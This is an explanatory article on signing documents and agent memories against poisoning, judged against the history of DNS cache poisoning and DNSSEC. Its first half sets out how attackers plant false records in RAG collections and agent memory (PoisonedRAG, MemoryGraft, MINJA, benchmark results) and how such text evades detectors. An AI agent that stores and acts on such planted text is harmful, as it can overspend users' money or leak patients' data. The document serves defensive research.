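# Cryptographic signing of retrieved content and agent memory, judged against the DNSSEC experience

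## What a signature proves, and how agents retrieve and remember

Cryptographic signing of retrieved content and agent memory is a proposed defence for AI agents, programs in which a language model plans steps and carries them out with tools such as a web browser or an email account. Much of the text an agent works from comes from documents it fetches to answer a question and notes it saved in earlier sessions, rather than from its user. Attackers can plant false material in these documents and notes. Under the proposal, whoever writes a document or a note attaches a digital signature, and the agent checks it before using the text.

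The Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers, is similarly vulnerable to forged data. Since the 1990s, engineers have tried to fix this with signatures, through the Domain Name System Security Extensions (DNSSEC). How far their experience applies to agents depends on what a signature proves and on what an agent does with a text between reading it and acting on it.

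### Hashes, signatures and keys

Signing starts with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. Designers build these functions so that finding two texts with the same hash is infeasible, which lets the hash stand in for the text.

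The signer holds a pair of keys, a private one that stays secret and a public one that anyone can have. To sign a text m, the signer combines the private key with the hash of m to produce a signature σ = Sign(private key, H(m)). Anyone with the public key can then run Verify(public key, m, σ), which accepts or rejects the signature. According to *Digital Signatures*, an overview page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an accepted signature gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards.

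On Monday, a user sets a spending limit for a travel-booking agent, and the agent saves the note "Flights: up to 400 euros" with a signature. On Tuesday, an intruder gets into the memory store and changes 400 to 4,000. On Wednesday, the agent fetches the note, hashes the current text and checks it against the signature. The check fails because the signature was made for the hash of the 400-euro text. The intruder cannot sign the altered note without the private key, which a careful operator keeps outside the store. If the agent then refuses to use the note, it fails closed. If it logs an error but still books by the altered limit, it fails open, and the signature does not protect the user.

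A message authentication code (MAC) does a similar job with one secret key instead of a key pair. Dang's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* specifies the version in common use, which combines a hash function with a secret key that both sides share. The travel agent could use HMAC for its notes, since it writes and reads them itself. A news site could not use it for its pages, because anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, and every reader would be able to forge the site's articles. For the same reason, a MAC cannot settle a dispute over who produced a message. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* lists non-repudiation as a further use of digital signatures, meaning that the recipient can show a third party that the signatory, and nobody else, produced the signature.

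Wednesday's check depended on the agent having the right public key. If the agent had read that key from the same store as the note, the intruder could have replaced both. A verifier therefore needs at least one public key that it accepts in advance, called a trust anchor. Trust can then extend along a chain in which the holder of the anchor signs a statement that a second key belongs to the travel department, and the department signs notes with that second key. One anchor can cover millions of keys this way, and a mistake at the anchor affects all of them.

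Signatures do not expire on their own. Monday's note would pass the same check ten years later, whether or not the limit still applied. Signers can prevent this by including an end date in the signed text, after which a verifier with a correct clock refuses it. Unpredictable problems, such as a stolen private key, require revocation, a declaration that nobody should rely on a key or a signed item any longer. Revocation works only if the verifier learns of it by consulting a list or querying a server, and somebody has to decide in advance what happens when the server does not respond. Short expiry dates reduce the dependence on revocation, but the signer must keep signing afresh. If the signer stops, through a fault or an oversight, correct data fails the check once its signature expires.

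### What a valid signature leaves open

Suppose the attacker sends the travel agent an email instead of tampering with the store. The email appears to come from the finance department and puts the limit at 4,000 euros. The agent accepts it, then saves and signs a note recording that limit. On Wednesday the signature check succeeds, because the agent did write the note and nobody has changed it since.

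The cryptography is working as designed. The standard definition of a secure signature scheme assumes that an attacker can have texts of his choice signed. It requires that he cannot, except with negligible probability, produce a valid signature on a text the signer never signed, so the guarantee does not cover texts that the signer did sign. An agent that signs whatever it decides to remember, and bases those decisions partly on strangers' emails, in practice lets an attacker get texts of his choice signed. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) raises the same objection to signed memory entries: the signature proves that some authorised component wrote the entry, but a hijacked plugin with permission to write can produce false entries with valid signatures.

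A signature doesn't prove that a note is true, and it also doesn't prove that the note is current or relevant. If the user later lowers the limit to 300 euros, an intruder who cannot forge signatures can still replace the new note with Monday's, which will verify. Preventing this requires an expiry date, a revocation or a version number inside the signed data. An intruder who deletes the note leaves no failing signature for the agent to notice. The agent may also fetch one traveller's limit while booking for another, or a rule about flights while booking a hotel. If the signer includes the owner and the subject in the signed data, a program can catch the first mistake, but search software chooses which notes to fetch, and a signature on a note doesn't cover that choice.

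A signature that identifies an author doesn't show that the author has permission to give an agent orders. A hotel's correctly signed web page might contain an instruction addressed to visiting agents, but the hotel has no authority over what somebody else's agent does. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) separates authorising a write to memory from acting on the stored value later, which requires further checks on the value's factual basis and on the permission to act.

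### How agents retrieve and remember

A language model on its own answers from what it absorbed in training, which has gaps and a cut-off date. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) supplies it with documents fetched for the question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, set out the usual arrangement. An operator gathers texts T₁ to T_d from Wikipedia, news sites or company files. A program called an encoder turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar matters get similar vectors. When a question Q arrives, a second encoder (sometimes the same one) turns it into a vector as well, and the retriever scores every text:

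S(Q, Tᵢ) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(Tᵢ))

Here f_Q and f_T are the two encoders, and Sim measures how close two vectors are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. The k highest-scoring texts go into the model's prompt with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. The formula does not consider authorship, so it ranks a passage from a national health agency and one that a stranger posted yesterday only by how close each is to the question.

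The software usually cuts long documents into passages before encoding them, which complicates signing because a publisher's signature on a whole page will not verify against a single passage. The operator can verify the page on arrival and then add its own signature to each passage, or keep hashes that tie each passage to the signed original. The vectors also need protection, because someone who alters them can change which passages are retrieved while every passage still verifies.

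Agent memory uses much the same machinery, except that the agent writes the collection. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of content: facts, such as a user's preferences; experiences, which record past tasks and how they turned out; and procedures, which are sequences of steps that the agent loads and follows when a similar task comes up. The paper also identifies four channels through which text is written to memory. An explicit instruction to remember something can trigger a write, as can a standing policy in the system prompt (the operator's permanent instructions to the model), which may tell the agent to save whatever seems important. The third channel is compaction, in which the agent summarises a session that has outgrown the amount of text the model can hold. The fourth is found in agents that turn a completed task into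 a reusable procedure.

In the last three channels, the model decides what to store and usually rewords it, so no outside author's signature could cover the result. The memory software may later compress entries and merge them with older ones, and each rewrite breaks any signature on the earlier text. Lin and colleagues point out that even an authorised summariser can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. When the restatement also omits that the claim came from an untrusted source, researchers call this laundering.

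The table follows a text from its author to the agent's action.

| Stage | What happens to the text | Where a signature could come in |
|---|---|---|
| Source | An author publishes a page, file or message | The author signs it |
| Ingestion or memory write | Software copies a document into the collection, or the agent saves a note | Software checks the author's signature; the operator or agent signs the stored item |
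| Indexing and storage | Software cuts, summarises, merges and encodes | The program that rewrites a text signs the new version and records what it drew on |
| Retrieval | A search picks the closest items | The agent checks each item and drops those that fail |
| Action | The model plans a step and calls a tool | A separate program checks the origin of the deciding text before a sensitive step |
| Removal | Somebody finds a bad item or a stolen key | The operator revokes it, along with items derived from it |

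Research has concentrated on the lower half of this path. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 studies published up to April 2026 by the point at which each attack or defence first acts. Of the 64 attacks, 42 begin with the document collection itself, compared with four of the 56 defences. Two of those four defences only trace the damage afterwards. The other two deal with provenance. One uses decentralised records and access control, and the other ties cryptographic evidence of origin to the answer.

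A program that knows an item's origin can use that knowledge to drop items that fail a check or, less strictly, to adjust their ranking. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a version of the second option on a memory benchmark seeded with false statements, adding a provenance term to the similarity score to favour items from trusted channels. The result was statistically indistinguishable from no defence (p = 0.80). The experiment covers only one scoring formula and one pattern of similarity scores, but it shows that a correct label of origin does not protect an agent whose retrieval software gives the label too little weight.

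### Three ways in for hostile text

Memory poisoning means getting false or hostile text stored in an agent's memory so that it affects later behaviour. It is particularly dangerous because it lasts. According to *Utility Under Attack*, an attacker who deceives a program without memory can affect at most one request, whereas a false statement that an agent saves once comes back in every later session that matches it. Microsoft (2026) warns that the assistant then treats the planted text as its user's legitimate preference, and lists malicious links as one way such text arrives.

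The most direct route is to write to the store. Zou and colleagues assumed in February 2024 that an attacker could insert a few texts into a RAG collection but could not read the rest of it or query the model. They planted five texts for each target question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the system gave the attacker's chosen answer to 97% of the target questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) noted that the method works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved for a question.

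Signing is most clearly useful against outsiders who write directly to the store an agent retrieves from, because without an approved key they cannot add a text that will pass a signature check at retrieval. Zou and colleagues also considered other attackers, including company insiders and people who edit Wikipedia. An insider may hold an approved key. If the operator signs a copy of Wikipedia, any false edits it contains get valid signatures too.

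A second way to plant false memories is through a source that the agent reads while working. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) studied a data-analysis agent running on GPT-4o. After the agent took in a documentation file from the attacker, its memory contained false records of successful past work. Ten of the 110 records were hostile, but they made up 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) that the agent retrieved over 12 routine requests. The December 2025 experiment counted retrievals and did not measure how often the agent acted on what it retrieved. It also relied on an agent that executes code it finds in documentation, which a cautious operator would forbid.

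Srivastava and He propose signing as a remedy but did not test it. The agent would keep its private key in a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor, and sign a record only after completing the task and validating the result. At retrieval it would discard every record without a valid signature. This would block records that didn't come from the agent's own finished work. But if a hostile document leads the agent to do a task badly and the validation step misses the error, the agent will still sign the record.

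For the third route, the attacker needs only a user account. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu et al., March 2025) introduced an attack called MINJA, in which the attacker sends ordinary queries and the agent itself writes and saves the false records. The attack assumes that all users share one memory, so a record from the attacker's session can be retrieved in another user's session. In tests on agents for web shopping, medical records and general questions, 98.2% of attempts got a false record stored, and the attacker's goal was met in 76.8% of trials on average. On the medical agent, success meant that a question about one patient led to another patient's data. If the agent had signed each record when saving it, all of these false records would have had valid signatures.

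Later work has found much lower success rates than MINJA reported. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the medical attack in January 2026. With an empty memory, it succeeded in 62% of trials on GPT-4o-mini and 52.94% on Llama-3.1-8B. When the agent started with six genuine records, two of them about the patient under attack, success dropped to 6.67% and 0% respectively. Nearly all of the false records still entered the Llama agent's memory, but the model followed the genuine examples instead. The test was small, with one pair of patients and 50 variants of the attack, but a medical agent in real use would have far more than six records.

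### Memory poisoning in 2026

The broadest study so far is by Dash and colleagues, from June 2026. They built a benchmark of 3,240 test cases covering six classes of attack and ran it on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both running GPT-OSS-120B. Hostile text reached the agents in web pages, emails, files and other outside material. The researchers then tested in a second session whether a stored entry influenced the agent's behaviour.

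| Agent | Hostile text stored | Influence on a later session, once stored |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 34.25% | 17.40% |
| HERMES | 66.67% | 64.70% |
| Average of the two | 50.46% | 41.05% |

The second column of figures counts only the cases in which storing succeeded. Multiplying the two rates for each class of attack and averaging the results gives an overall success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for HERMES. Both agents run the same model, so the eightfold difference must come from their design. HERMES saves more readily and loads its memory into the opening instructions of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool.

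Dash and colleagues also tried four existing detectors of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that a model reads. The best detector caught 67.67% of the hostile texts, with false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. It caught 84.44% of the texts in the more conspicuous classes, such as outright commands to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary facts or records. Retraining the detectors on memory poisoning hardly helped. This is the best argument for recording provenance, because a false note that can't be detected from its wording might still be detected from its origin. Dash and colleagues recommend tracking the origin of every entry when it is written, but they did not test signatures or any other form of provenance.

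The study's averages come from a single model, and for email, web pages and the chat service Slack, the test delivered the hostile text as a labelled block instead of through the agent's own tools. The study measures only one of the three routes, the poisoned source. It excludes attackers who write to the store directly, attackers who act as users, and memories that several users share.

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026) compared memory systems by adding hostile text to one tool result and tracking its effect on the agent's later tasks. With the model GPT-5.6-Luna and five open-source memory systems, the text affected at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the system. Four of the systems stored the text in almost every run. The fifth, Mem0, stored it in about 61% of runs, possibly because it extracts separate facts from a session and loses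 some of the rest.

Two of their findings matter particularly for signing. First, the hostile text spread to other entries. Of the sessions that retrieved it, between 18% and 40% (again depending on the system) drew at least partly on entries that the agent had written after the original, or had rewritten to include it. An agent that signs its own notes would sign these entries too, and revoking the original would leave them in force unless someone had kept a lineage, a record of which items each entry came from. Second, in agreement with the medical retest, the hostile text came up less often in all five systems when the memory already held about 50 sessions of genuine conversation. In one system it no longer affected any later task, but in another it still affected at least one task in 45% of runs.

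Like an agent, a DNS resolver stores and reuses information from machines that other people run. The resolver is the server that looks up names for users, and it caches each answer and gives it to everyone who asks until it expires. One forged answer can therefore mislead many later users, much as one false note can mislead an agent in many later sessions. DNSSEC adds signatures so that the resolver can check an answer before relying on it. But a resolver passes on the signed data unchanged, while an agent rewrites much of what it keeps, so the DNS experience applies more directly to signed documents than to signed memories.

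## DNS cache poisoning and how DNSSEC is meant to stop it

When somebody opens www.example.org, a small program on the device called the stub resolver sends the name to a recursive resolver, a server usually run by an internet provider, an employer or a company such as Google. If the recursive resolver does not have the address in its cache, it works through the name from right to left. A root server refers it to the servers for org, one of those refers it to the servers for example.org, and one of these returns the address. Each set of servers holds the data for one zone, a part of the namespace under a single operator, so this lookup passes through three zones.

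The answer comes with a time to live, the number of seconds for which a resolver may reuse it. Caching greatly reduces the load on the root and org servers, but it also allows cache poisoning, in which an attacker gets a false address into a resolver's cache. If the resolver has a million users and the false address is for a bank, every user who looks up the bank before the entry expires gets the wrong address.

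Attackers can use cache poisoning to redirect web traffic and email, among other things, according to *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning* (2008), a warning from CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the repair of software flaws. The harm can outlast the cache entry. Website owners now commonly obtain security certificates by proving that they control a domain, and a forged DNS answer can help an impostor fake that proof (Man, Qian and colleagues, *DNS Cache Poisoning Attack Reloaded*, 2020).

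Without signatures, a resolver has little way to tell a genuine reply from a forged one. Queries and replies usually travel as single packets, and the sender's address on a packet is easy to fake. The main safeguard is a 16-bit transaction number in the query, which the reply must repeat. The resolver accepts the first matching reply and ignores any that arrive later. An attacker who can watch the traffic can read the number, but one who can't (an "off-path" attacker) has to guess it among 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possibilities before the genuine reply arrives.

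### The 2008 disclosure

The earliest forgeries required no guessing, because resolvers in the 1990s cached extra records that came with an answer, even records about someone else's domain. In July 1997 Eugene Kashpureff, a founder of the unofficial domain registry AlterNIC, used this to redirect visitors of InterNIC, the official registry, to his own site. Software makers then changed resolvers to discard data about names outside the domain they had queried, so attackers had to guess a query's details to forge an answer to it.

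Specialists knew that 65,536 possible transaction numbers was a small range. According to *From IP to transport and beyond* (2022), Paul Vixie suggested in 1995 that resolvers should also vary the port from which they send each query, and Daniel Bernstein warned in 2002 against relying on the transaction number alone. Amit Klein found in 2007 that the widely used resolver BIND and Microsoft's Windows resolver chose transaction numbers in ways that made the numbers easier to guess.

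*Unilateral Antidotes to DNS Cache Poisoning* (2012) explains why few operators acted on these warnings. A popular name is nearly always in the cache, so an attacker seemed to get only one brief chance each time the entry expired. In 2008 Dan Kaminsky found a way to start new attempts without waiting for anything to expire, and a single success still put false data about the target domain into the cache. With unlimited attempts, an attacker with a one-in-65,536 chance each time is almost certain to succeed.

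A port is a number that directs a packet to the right program on a computer. In 2008, many resolvers sent all their queries from one port, so an attacker knew where to send forged replies. The remedy was Vixie's old suggestion of picking a random port for every query. A port number has 16 bits, as does the query ID, so the attacker now had to match one combination out of nearly 2¹⁶ × 2¹⁶ = 2³², or about 4.3 billion. The total is slightly lower because some ports are unavailable.

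The flaw was in the protocol, and Kaminsky told Internet News that it affected every vendor's product. CERT/CC began notifying vendors in April 2008, and they released their patches together on 8 July, a month before Kaminsky presented the details. Vixie, who coordinated the vendors' response, wrote in CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game* that the early warnings went mostly to large DNS software vendors because a few patches there would protect many users.

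Vixie called the patch a "temporary workaround" and signing the long-term fix, but he saw no chance of getting the root or .com zones signed soon enough. The Internet Systems Consortium (ISC), which maintains BIND, wrote in its notice on the "Kaminsky bug" (2008) that "DNSSEC is the only full solution". CERT/CC agreed that random ports could not prevent poisoning completely, though it expected them to make attacks impractical.

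### Seventeen years of repairs

From the start, the patch gave no benefit to resolvers behind some home routers and company firewalls. Such devices often replace the port number on outgoing packets, and Vixie reported in July 2008 that many of them substituted predictable ones.

Most later attacks tried to avoid having to guess the port. *POPS* (2025), a survey of the field, describes several ways to predict the port or force the use of a known one, each of which leaves only the transaction number to guess. Researchers first showed in 2013 that an attacker could also exploit the splitting of large replies into several packets. Only the first packet contains the port and the transaction number, so an attacker who replaces a later packet needs neither.

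Man and colleagues revived the classic attack in 2020 under the name SAD DNS. Operating systems limit how many error messages they send per second, and because all senders share the limit, an outsider could use it to infer which port a resolver had open. The attacker could then guess the port and the transaction number separately, with about 65,000 possibilities each, instead of guessing both at once from four billion combinations. The researchers found that over 34% of the internet's open resolvers were vulnerable, along with 85% of popular public services, including Google's. With permission, they also tested the attack successfully on a working resolver that handled 70 million queries a day.

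Makers of DNS software could do little about SAD DNS. NLnet Labs, which develops the resolver Unbound, told users that the weakness was in the operating system's networking code and that they should update the kernel. Keyu Man wrote in APNIC's *Modern OSes are prone to side-channel-based DNS cache poisoning attacks* (2021) that the Linux developers had randomised the ICMP rate limit and that most of the large public services had patched their systems.

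On 22 October 2025, ISC disclosed two more cache poisoning flaws in BIND and rated each 8.6 out of 10 for severity. *Cache poisoning due to weak PRNG* (2025) describes a weakness in BIND's random number generator that let an attacker, in some circumstances, predict both the port and the transaction number. Klein, who had reported predictable numbers in BIND in 2007, found this flaw with Omer Ben Simhon. *Cache poisoning attacks with unsolicited RRs* (2025) describes how BIND was too lenient about which records it accepted from an answer, much as resolvers had been in 1997. ISC knew of no attacks using either flaw. Help Net Security reported soon afterwards that somebody had published demonstration code for the second flaw, but that no attacks had been seen.

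All these repairs made two numbers secret again or tightened the rules on what to accept. Signatures make the secrecy unnecessary. If example.org has signed its address and the resolver checks the signature, the resolver rejects a forged address even when the attacker has guessed both numbers or read them from the network path.

### Validating one name from the root down

DNSSEC signs the data instead of the connection. A zone's operator can prepare the signatures in advance, and any server or cache can pass them on without holding a private key. A resolver can still check data that reaches it through other servers.

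The operator groups the zone's records into sets, each containing all the records of one type for one name, such as the addresses of www.example.org. It signs each set and publishes the signature in an RRSIG record, along with the name of the signing zone and the dates between which the signature is valid. The zone's public keys are in its DNSKEY records. Most zones have two key pairs. The zone-signing key signs the ordinary data, and the key-signing key signs only the set of DNSKEY records.

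Anyone could generate two key pairs and claim to be example.org, so a resolver needs confirmation from the parent zone that the keys are genuine. The parent provides this in a DS record, which contains a hash of the child's key-signing key. The org zone publishes the DS record for example.org, and the root zone publishes the one for org. The resolver already has the root's key as its trust anchor, so even with an empty cache it can verify org's keys and then example.org's.

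| Zone | What the resolver fetches | What it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The root's DNSKEY set | The set includes the trust anchor, and that key signed the set |
| Root | The DS record for org | The root's zone-signing key signed it |
| org | org's DNSKEY set | One key's hash equals the DS record, and that key signed the set |
| org | The DS record for example.org | org's zone-signing key signed it |
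| example.org | example.org's DNSKEY set | One key's hash equals the DS record, and that key signed the set |
| example.org | The address of www.example.org | example.org's zone-signing key signed it, and the dates are current |

An impostor who substitutes his own key for example.org's fails at the fifth row, because his key would need to have the same hash as the genuine one. Using two keys saves work because the DS record depends only on the key-signing key, so example.org can replace its zone-signing key without asking org to change anything. Replacing the key-signing key requires the two zones to coordinate, and a mistake there breaks the chain.

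### Proving that a name does not exist

Signatures on existing records cannot authenticate a reply that a record does not exist. An attacker could block access to www.example.org by forging a reply that the name does not exist, and the operator cannot sign a separate denial in advance for every mistyped name that someone might look up.

DNSSEC proves that a name does not exist by signing the gaps between the names that do. The operator sorts the names in the zone and publishes a signed NSEC record for each pair of neighbours. If alpha.example.org comes directly before delta.example.org, the NSEC record naming the two proves that neither beta.example.org nor any other name between them exists. An attacker cannot use the record to hide delta, because delta is an endpoint of the gap and not inside it.

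NSEC records reduce privacy because anyone can follow them from one name to the next and list the whole zone. A later variant, NSEC3, sorts hashes of the names instead, which makes listing harder, but an attacker can still hash likely names and compare the results with the hashes in the records.

Agent memory has no counterpart to this by default. To notice a deleted note, an agent would need a signed list of what the store should contain, or something similar to NSEC, and its operator would have to re-sign part of it with every new note.

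### Secure, insecure and bogus

A validating resolver sorts answers into three classes. An answer is secure if every check from the trust anchor down succeeds. The resolver then sets the Authenticated Data (AD) bit in its reply to tell the user's device that it has validated the data. An answer is bogus if the chain shows that the zone is signed but a check fails, for instance because a signature is missing, invalid or expired. The resolver withholds a bogus answer and returns a general server error instead.

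Insecure answers come from unsigned zones. Suppose the owner of example.org has never set up DNSSEC. When the resolver looks for example.org's DS record in org, it receives a signed proof that there is none. It then accepts the address without a signature, as it would have before DNSSEC, and leaves the AD bit unset.

The designers had little choice but to let resolvers accept unsigned data, because refusing it would have cut users off from almost every website when DNSSEC began. Signed zones stay protected because a parent zone such as org signs a proof when a zone beneath it is unsigned. If an attacker strips the signatures from a signed zone's answer, the resolver has no such proof and treats the answer as bogus rather than insecure. The web has no equivalent of org to confirm that a site does not sign its pages, so an agent that accepts unsigned pages cannot tell a page that never had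 a signature from one whose signature an attacker removed, unless it learns from elsewhere which sites sign.

DNSSEC protects a user only when the domain's owner has signed the zone and the resolver's operator has turned on validation. Names in unsigned zones therefore remain exposed to every attack described above, even when the resolver validates. SIDN, the registry for .nl, writes that DNSSEC's effectiveness depends on universal adoption. This slightly overstates the requirement, because each signed name gains protection at each resolver that validates.

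### Where validation does not help

DNSSEC encrypts nothing, so anyone on the network path can still see which names a user looks up. Khan and Goodwin explain in *What is DNSSEC (DNS security extensions)?* that privacy requires a separate protocol such as TLS. They also treat domain theft as a matter of DNS security in general, outside DNSSEC itself. Most owners manage a domain through an account at a registrar, the company that sold it to them. An intruder who takes over that account can have the parent publish a DS record for a new key and then sign any records they like. Every check in the table will succeed, because the chain of trust relies on whatever the registrar passed to the parent.

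A dishonest domain owner can deceive users without breaking into anything. Someone who registers a misspelling of a bank's name can sign the zone correctly, and a resolver will classify its address as secure. The signature shows only that the address came from the misspelled domain, so it doesn't help a customer who misread the name.

DNSSEC as usually deployed does not protect the step between the recursive resolver and the user's device. Most devices do not validate signatures themselves and rely on the recursive resolver's AD bit, which is unsigned, so anyone who can forge replies to the device can forge the bit too. CERT/CC warned in 2008 that stub resolvers were also at risk. Vixie thought the danger was smaller there, because a device that does not cache cannot reuse a false answer, but Man and colleagues note that modern operating systems and browsers do keep caches. *Cross User/App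 Network Attacks* (2026) describes how a malicious app without special privileges on the victim's device can help a remote attacker get the stub resolver to accept a forged answer. Validation at the recursive resolver cannot stop this, because the forged answer never passes through it. The device would have to validate answers itself or use a protected connection to a resolver it trusts.

### A formal search for weaknesses

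In *Mind the Gap*, Zhang, Bertino and colleagues (2026; first version December 2025) tested whether the rules of DNSSEC do what their designers intended. They translated parts of ten DNSSEC specifications into a logical model and used two programs, Tamarin and ProVerif, to search for sequences of messages that would violate 23 stated properties. The modelled attacker could read, alter, inject and replay all traffic and run its own zones, but could not steal an honest zone's private key or break the cryptography. Some checks took less than a second, and one took 90.7 hours.

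Seventeen properties held. Among them is the central promise of DNSSEC, which the researchers write as

∀D: Accepted(D) ⇒ ∃Z, σ: Owns(Z, D) ∧ IssuedSig(Z, D, σ)

In words, the property is that whenever a resolver accepts data, a zone with authority over that data has signed it. Three of the six properties that failed correspond to attacks that specialists already knew. The first is listing names through NSEC. In the second, an attacker on the network path changes the label for the signature algorithm to one the resolver does not support, so the resolver treats a signed zone as insecure. In the third, a user asks the resolver to skip validation, and unchecked data enters the cache and causes errors for other users.

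The most serious new flaw breaks DNSSEC's central promise and arises when a resolver combines several specifications. A domain owner can publish a wildcard, such as *.example.org, to answer for all names under example.org that have no entry of their own. Resolvers had rules for working out which wildcard a signature covered, but no rule requiring the wildcard to be inside the signer's own zone. The owner of one domain could therefore put a genuine signature on an answer that covered neighbouring domains it had no authority over, and some resolvers would later serve that answer to users with the AD bit set.

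The attack works only if the resolver builds new answers from cached records and the parent zone uses NSEC and has a record covering the target name. It cannot replace arbitrary existing entries in the parent zone. In a scan on 1 May 2026, Zhang and colleagues found 62,618 open resolvers that validated, of which 3,742 (6.0%) built answers this way. In September, 51 of 1,438 top-level domains returned the kind of record the attack requires. These figures count possible targets, not successful attacks.

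The major resolvers BIND, Unbound, Knot Resolver and PowerDNS lacked the check. Unbound still blocked the main form of the attack because it validated the constructed answer again before serving it. All four makers have released fixes. ISC (2026) published BIND's fix in July, rated the flaw's severity at 7.5, and knew of no exploitation.

Another of the new flaws arises when operators temporarily switch off validation for a domain whose signatures are broken, a measure known as a negative trust anchor. Zhang and colleagues found that records a resolver accepts during this period can stay in the cache after validation resumes. If the resolver reuses them without checking, an attacker who planted them can make existing names appear not to exist. BIND, PowerDNS and Technitium all failed tests of this kind, while Unbound and Knot Resolver checked each record's status before reuse. When the researchers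 added a rule to clear the affected records, the flaw no longer appeared. An agent's memory can go wrong in the same way if the agent saves notes while its checks are off and later treats everything in the store as checked.

The remaining new flaw also makes existing names appear missing when a resolver combines inconsistent NSEC and NSEC3 proofs. The model's keys never change, so it cannot reveal problems with key rollover, and it excludes attacks that overload a resolver with checks that take a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues still advise operators to install the fixes and keep validation on. That seems right, since the wildcard flaw required particular conditions and anyone can forge data for an unsigned zone without those conditions.

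### A patch that each operator could install alone

Random ports protected a resolver's users as soon as its operator installed an update, without action by anyone else. DNSSEC required domain owners to sign, registrars and registries to pass on keys, the root to publish them, and resolver operators to validate. In the July 2008 discussion below Vixie's article, David Conrad of ICANN, which coordinates the domain name system, argued that even a signed root would do little against Kaminsky's attack in the near future. Only four top-level domains were signed, and very few resolvers validated. Users also could not tell a failed validation from a network fault, so a provider that switched validation on could expect many expensive support calls and would be strongly tempted to switch it off again.

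The patch removed much of the urgency to deploy DNSSEC. *Off-Path Hacking* (2013) says people believed random ports were enough to stop off-path attackers, which "reduced the motivation for deployment". In 2020, Man and colleagues still described port randomisation as the most important obstacle to poisoning, and attributed DNSSEC's slow spread to incentives and compatibility problems.

It is hard to establish how much the patch delayed signing, because we can't know what would have happened without it. The alarm may also have helped, since the root was first signed in July 2010, two years after the disclosure. The patch was plainly the right decision at the time, because the alternative was to leave nearly every resolver open to attack while hundreds of organisations negotiated. But there is good support for the weaker claim that once an easy measure had made attacks rare, each owner or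 operator had less to gain from a harder one that depended on everybody else.

An operator can start signing an AI agent's own notes, or protecting them with a MAC, immediately, because the operator controls both the writing and the checking. Signing web documents requires publishers to sign them and agents to check the signatures. An operator who can filter suspicious text without publishers' help has the same reason to wait that resolver operators had after 2008.

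## Measurements of DNSSEC adoption and what they say about incentives

DNSSEC adoption is 36%, 7% or about 0.5%, depending on what one counts. *Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (Barbara Jantzen and Peter Thomassen, APNIC, 2026) gives 2025 figures of 36% for validation by users' resolvers and 7% for domains with a DS record in the parent zone (secure delegation). The third figure comes from Cloudflare Radar, which publishes statistics about Cloudflare's public resolver, 1.1.1.1. TechnologyChecker retrieved it for *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026) on 1 October 2026, when the September data were still provisional.

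| What the figure counts | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Domains with a DS record in the parent zone | All domains | 7% (2025) |
| Users whose resolvers reject a bad signature | Internet users | 36% (2025) |
| Queries for names in signed domains | Queries to 1.1.1.1 | 10.36% (September 2026) |
| Queries for such names that also had protection between the resolver and the user | Queries to 1.1.1.1 | 0.54% (September 2026) |

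A fifth quantity, the number of domains that publish signatures, is higher than the number with a DS record. Measurements of signed web pages for AI agents will need similar distinctions, because a page can carry a signature that no agent can trace to a trust anchor, and an agent that can check signatures may not do so.

### Counting domains

Many domain owners publish keys and signatures but never have the parent zone publish the matching DS record. Resolvers then treat the domain as insecure, as if the owner had signed nothing. The website still works, so the owner gets no warning.

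Researchers measure DNSSEC adoption using zone files, the lists of registered domains that some registries make available. The .com file shows which domains have a DS record, and a query to each domain's own servers shows whether it publishes keys. Many zones do not let outsiders list their names, and *Measuring the use of DNSSEC* (2023), by APNIC, the internet address registry for Asia and the Pacific, says that an exact count of all domain names is practically impossible. When APNIC asked Google's chatbot Bard what share of names were signed, it answered about 40%. The registry operator's figures at the time were 4.3% for .com and 5.3% for .net.

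Signing is much more common under some national domains. About 60% of .nl domains were signed in 2023, and the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish domains were all above 50%. The worldwide average stays low largely because .com, where the signing rate is low, has 159.4 million domains, 42% of the total.

A count of domains gives an abandoned hobby site the same weight as google.com. In 2023, Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon did not sign the domains behind their main services, which receive a large share of all queries. The count also can't show whether a domain's signatures are still valid.

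### Testing resolvers through advertisements

The 36% comes from a measurement that APNIC has run daily since 2014. APNIC's *How we measure* (2023) explains that most resolvers serve only their own customers, so the researchers cannot query them directly and instead buy online advertisements that contain a small script. When the advertisement appears, the script makes the user's browser fetch two web addresses, one with a validly signed domain name and one with a deliberately invalid signature. Each advertisement uses names that nobody has looked up before, so no cache can answer and the queries have to reach APNIC's own servers.

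If APNIC's logs show that the user's resolver requested the keys and DS records of both names, and that the browser fetched the first address but never the second, the resolver must have rejected the bad signature. APNIC counts this user as validating. If a resolver requested the keys but the browser still fetched both addresses, APNIC counts the user as partially validating. This usually means that the device has several resolvers. When the first one returns an error for the bad name, the device tries the next, so a single resolver that doesn't check signatures can let a forged answer through.

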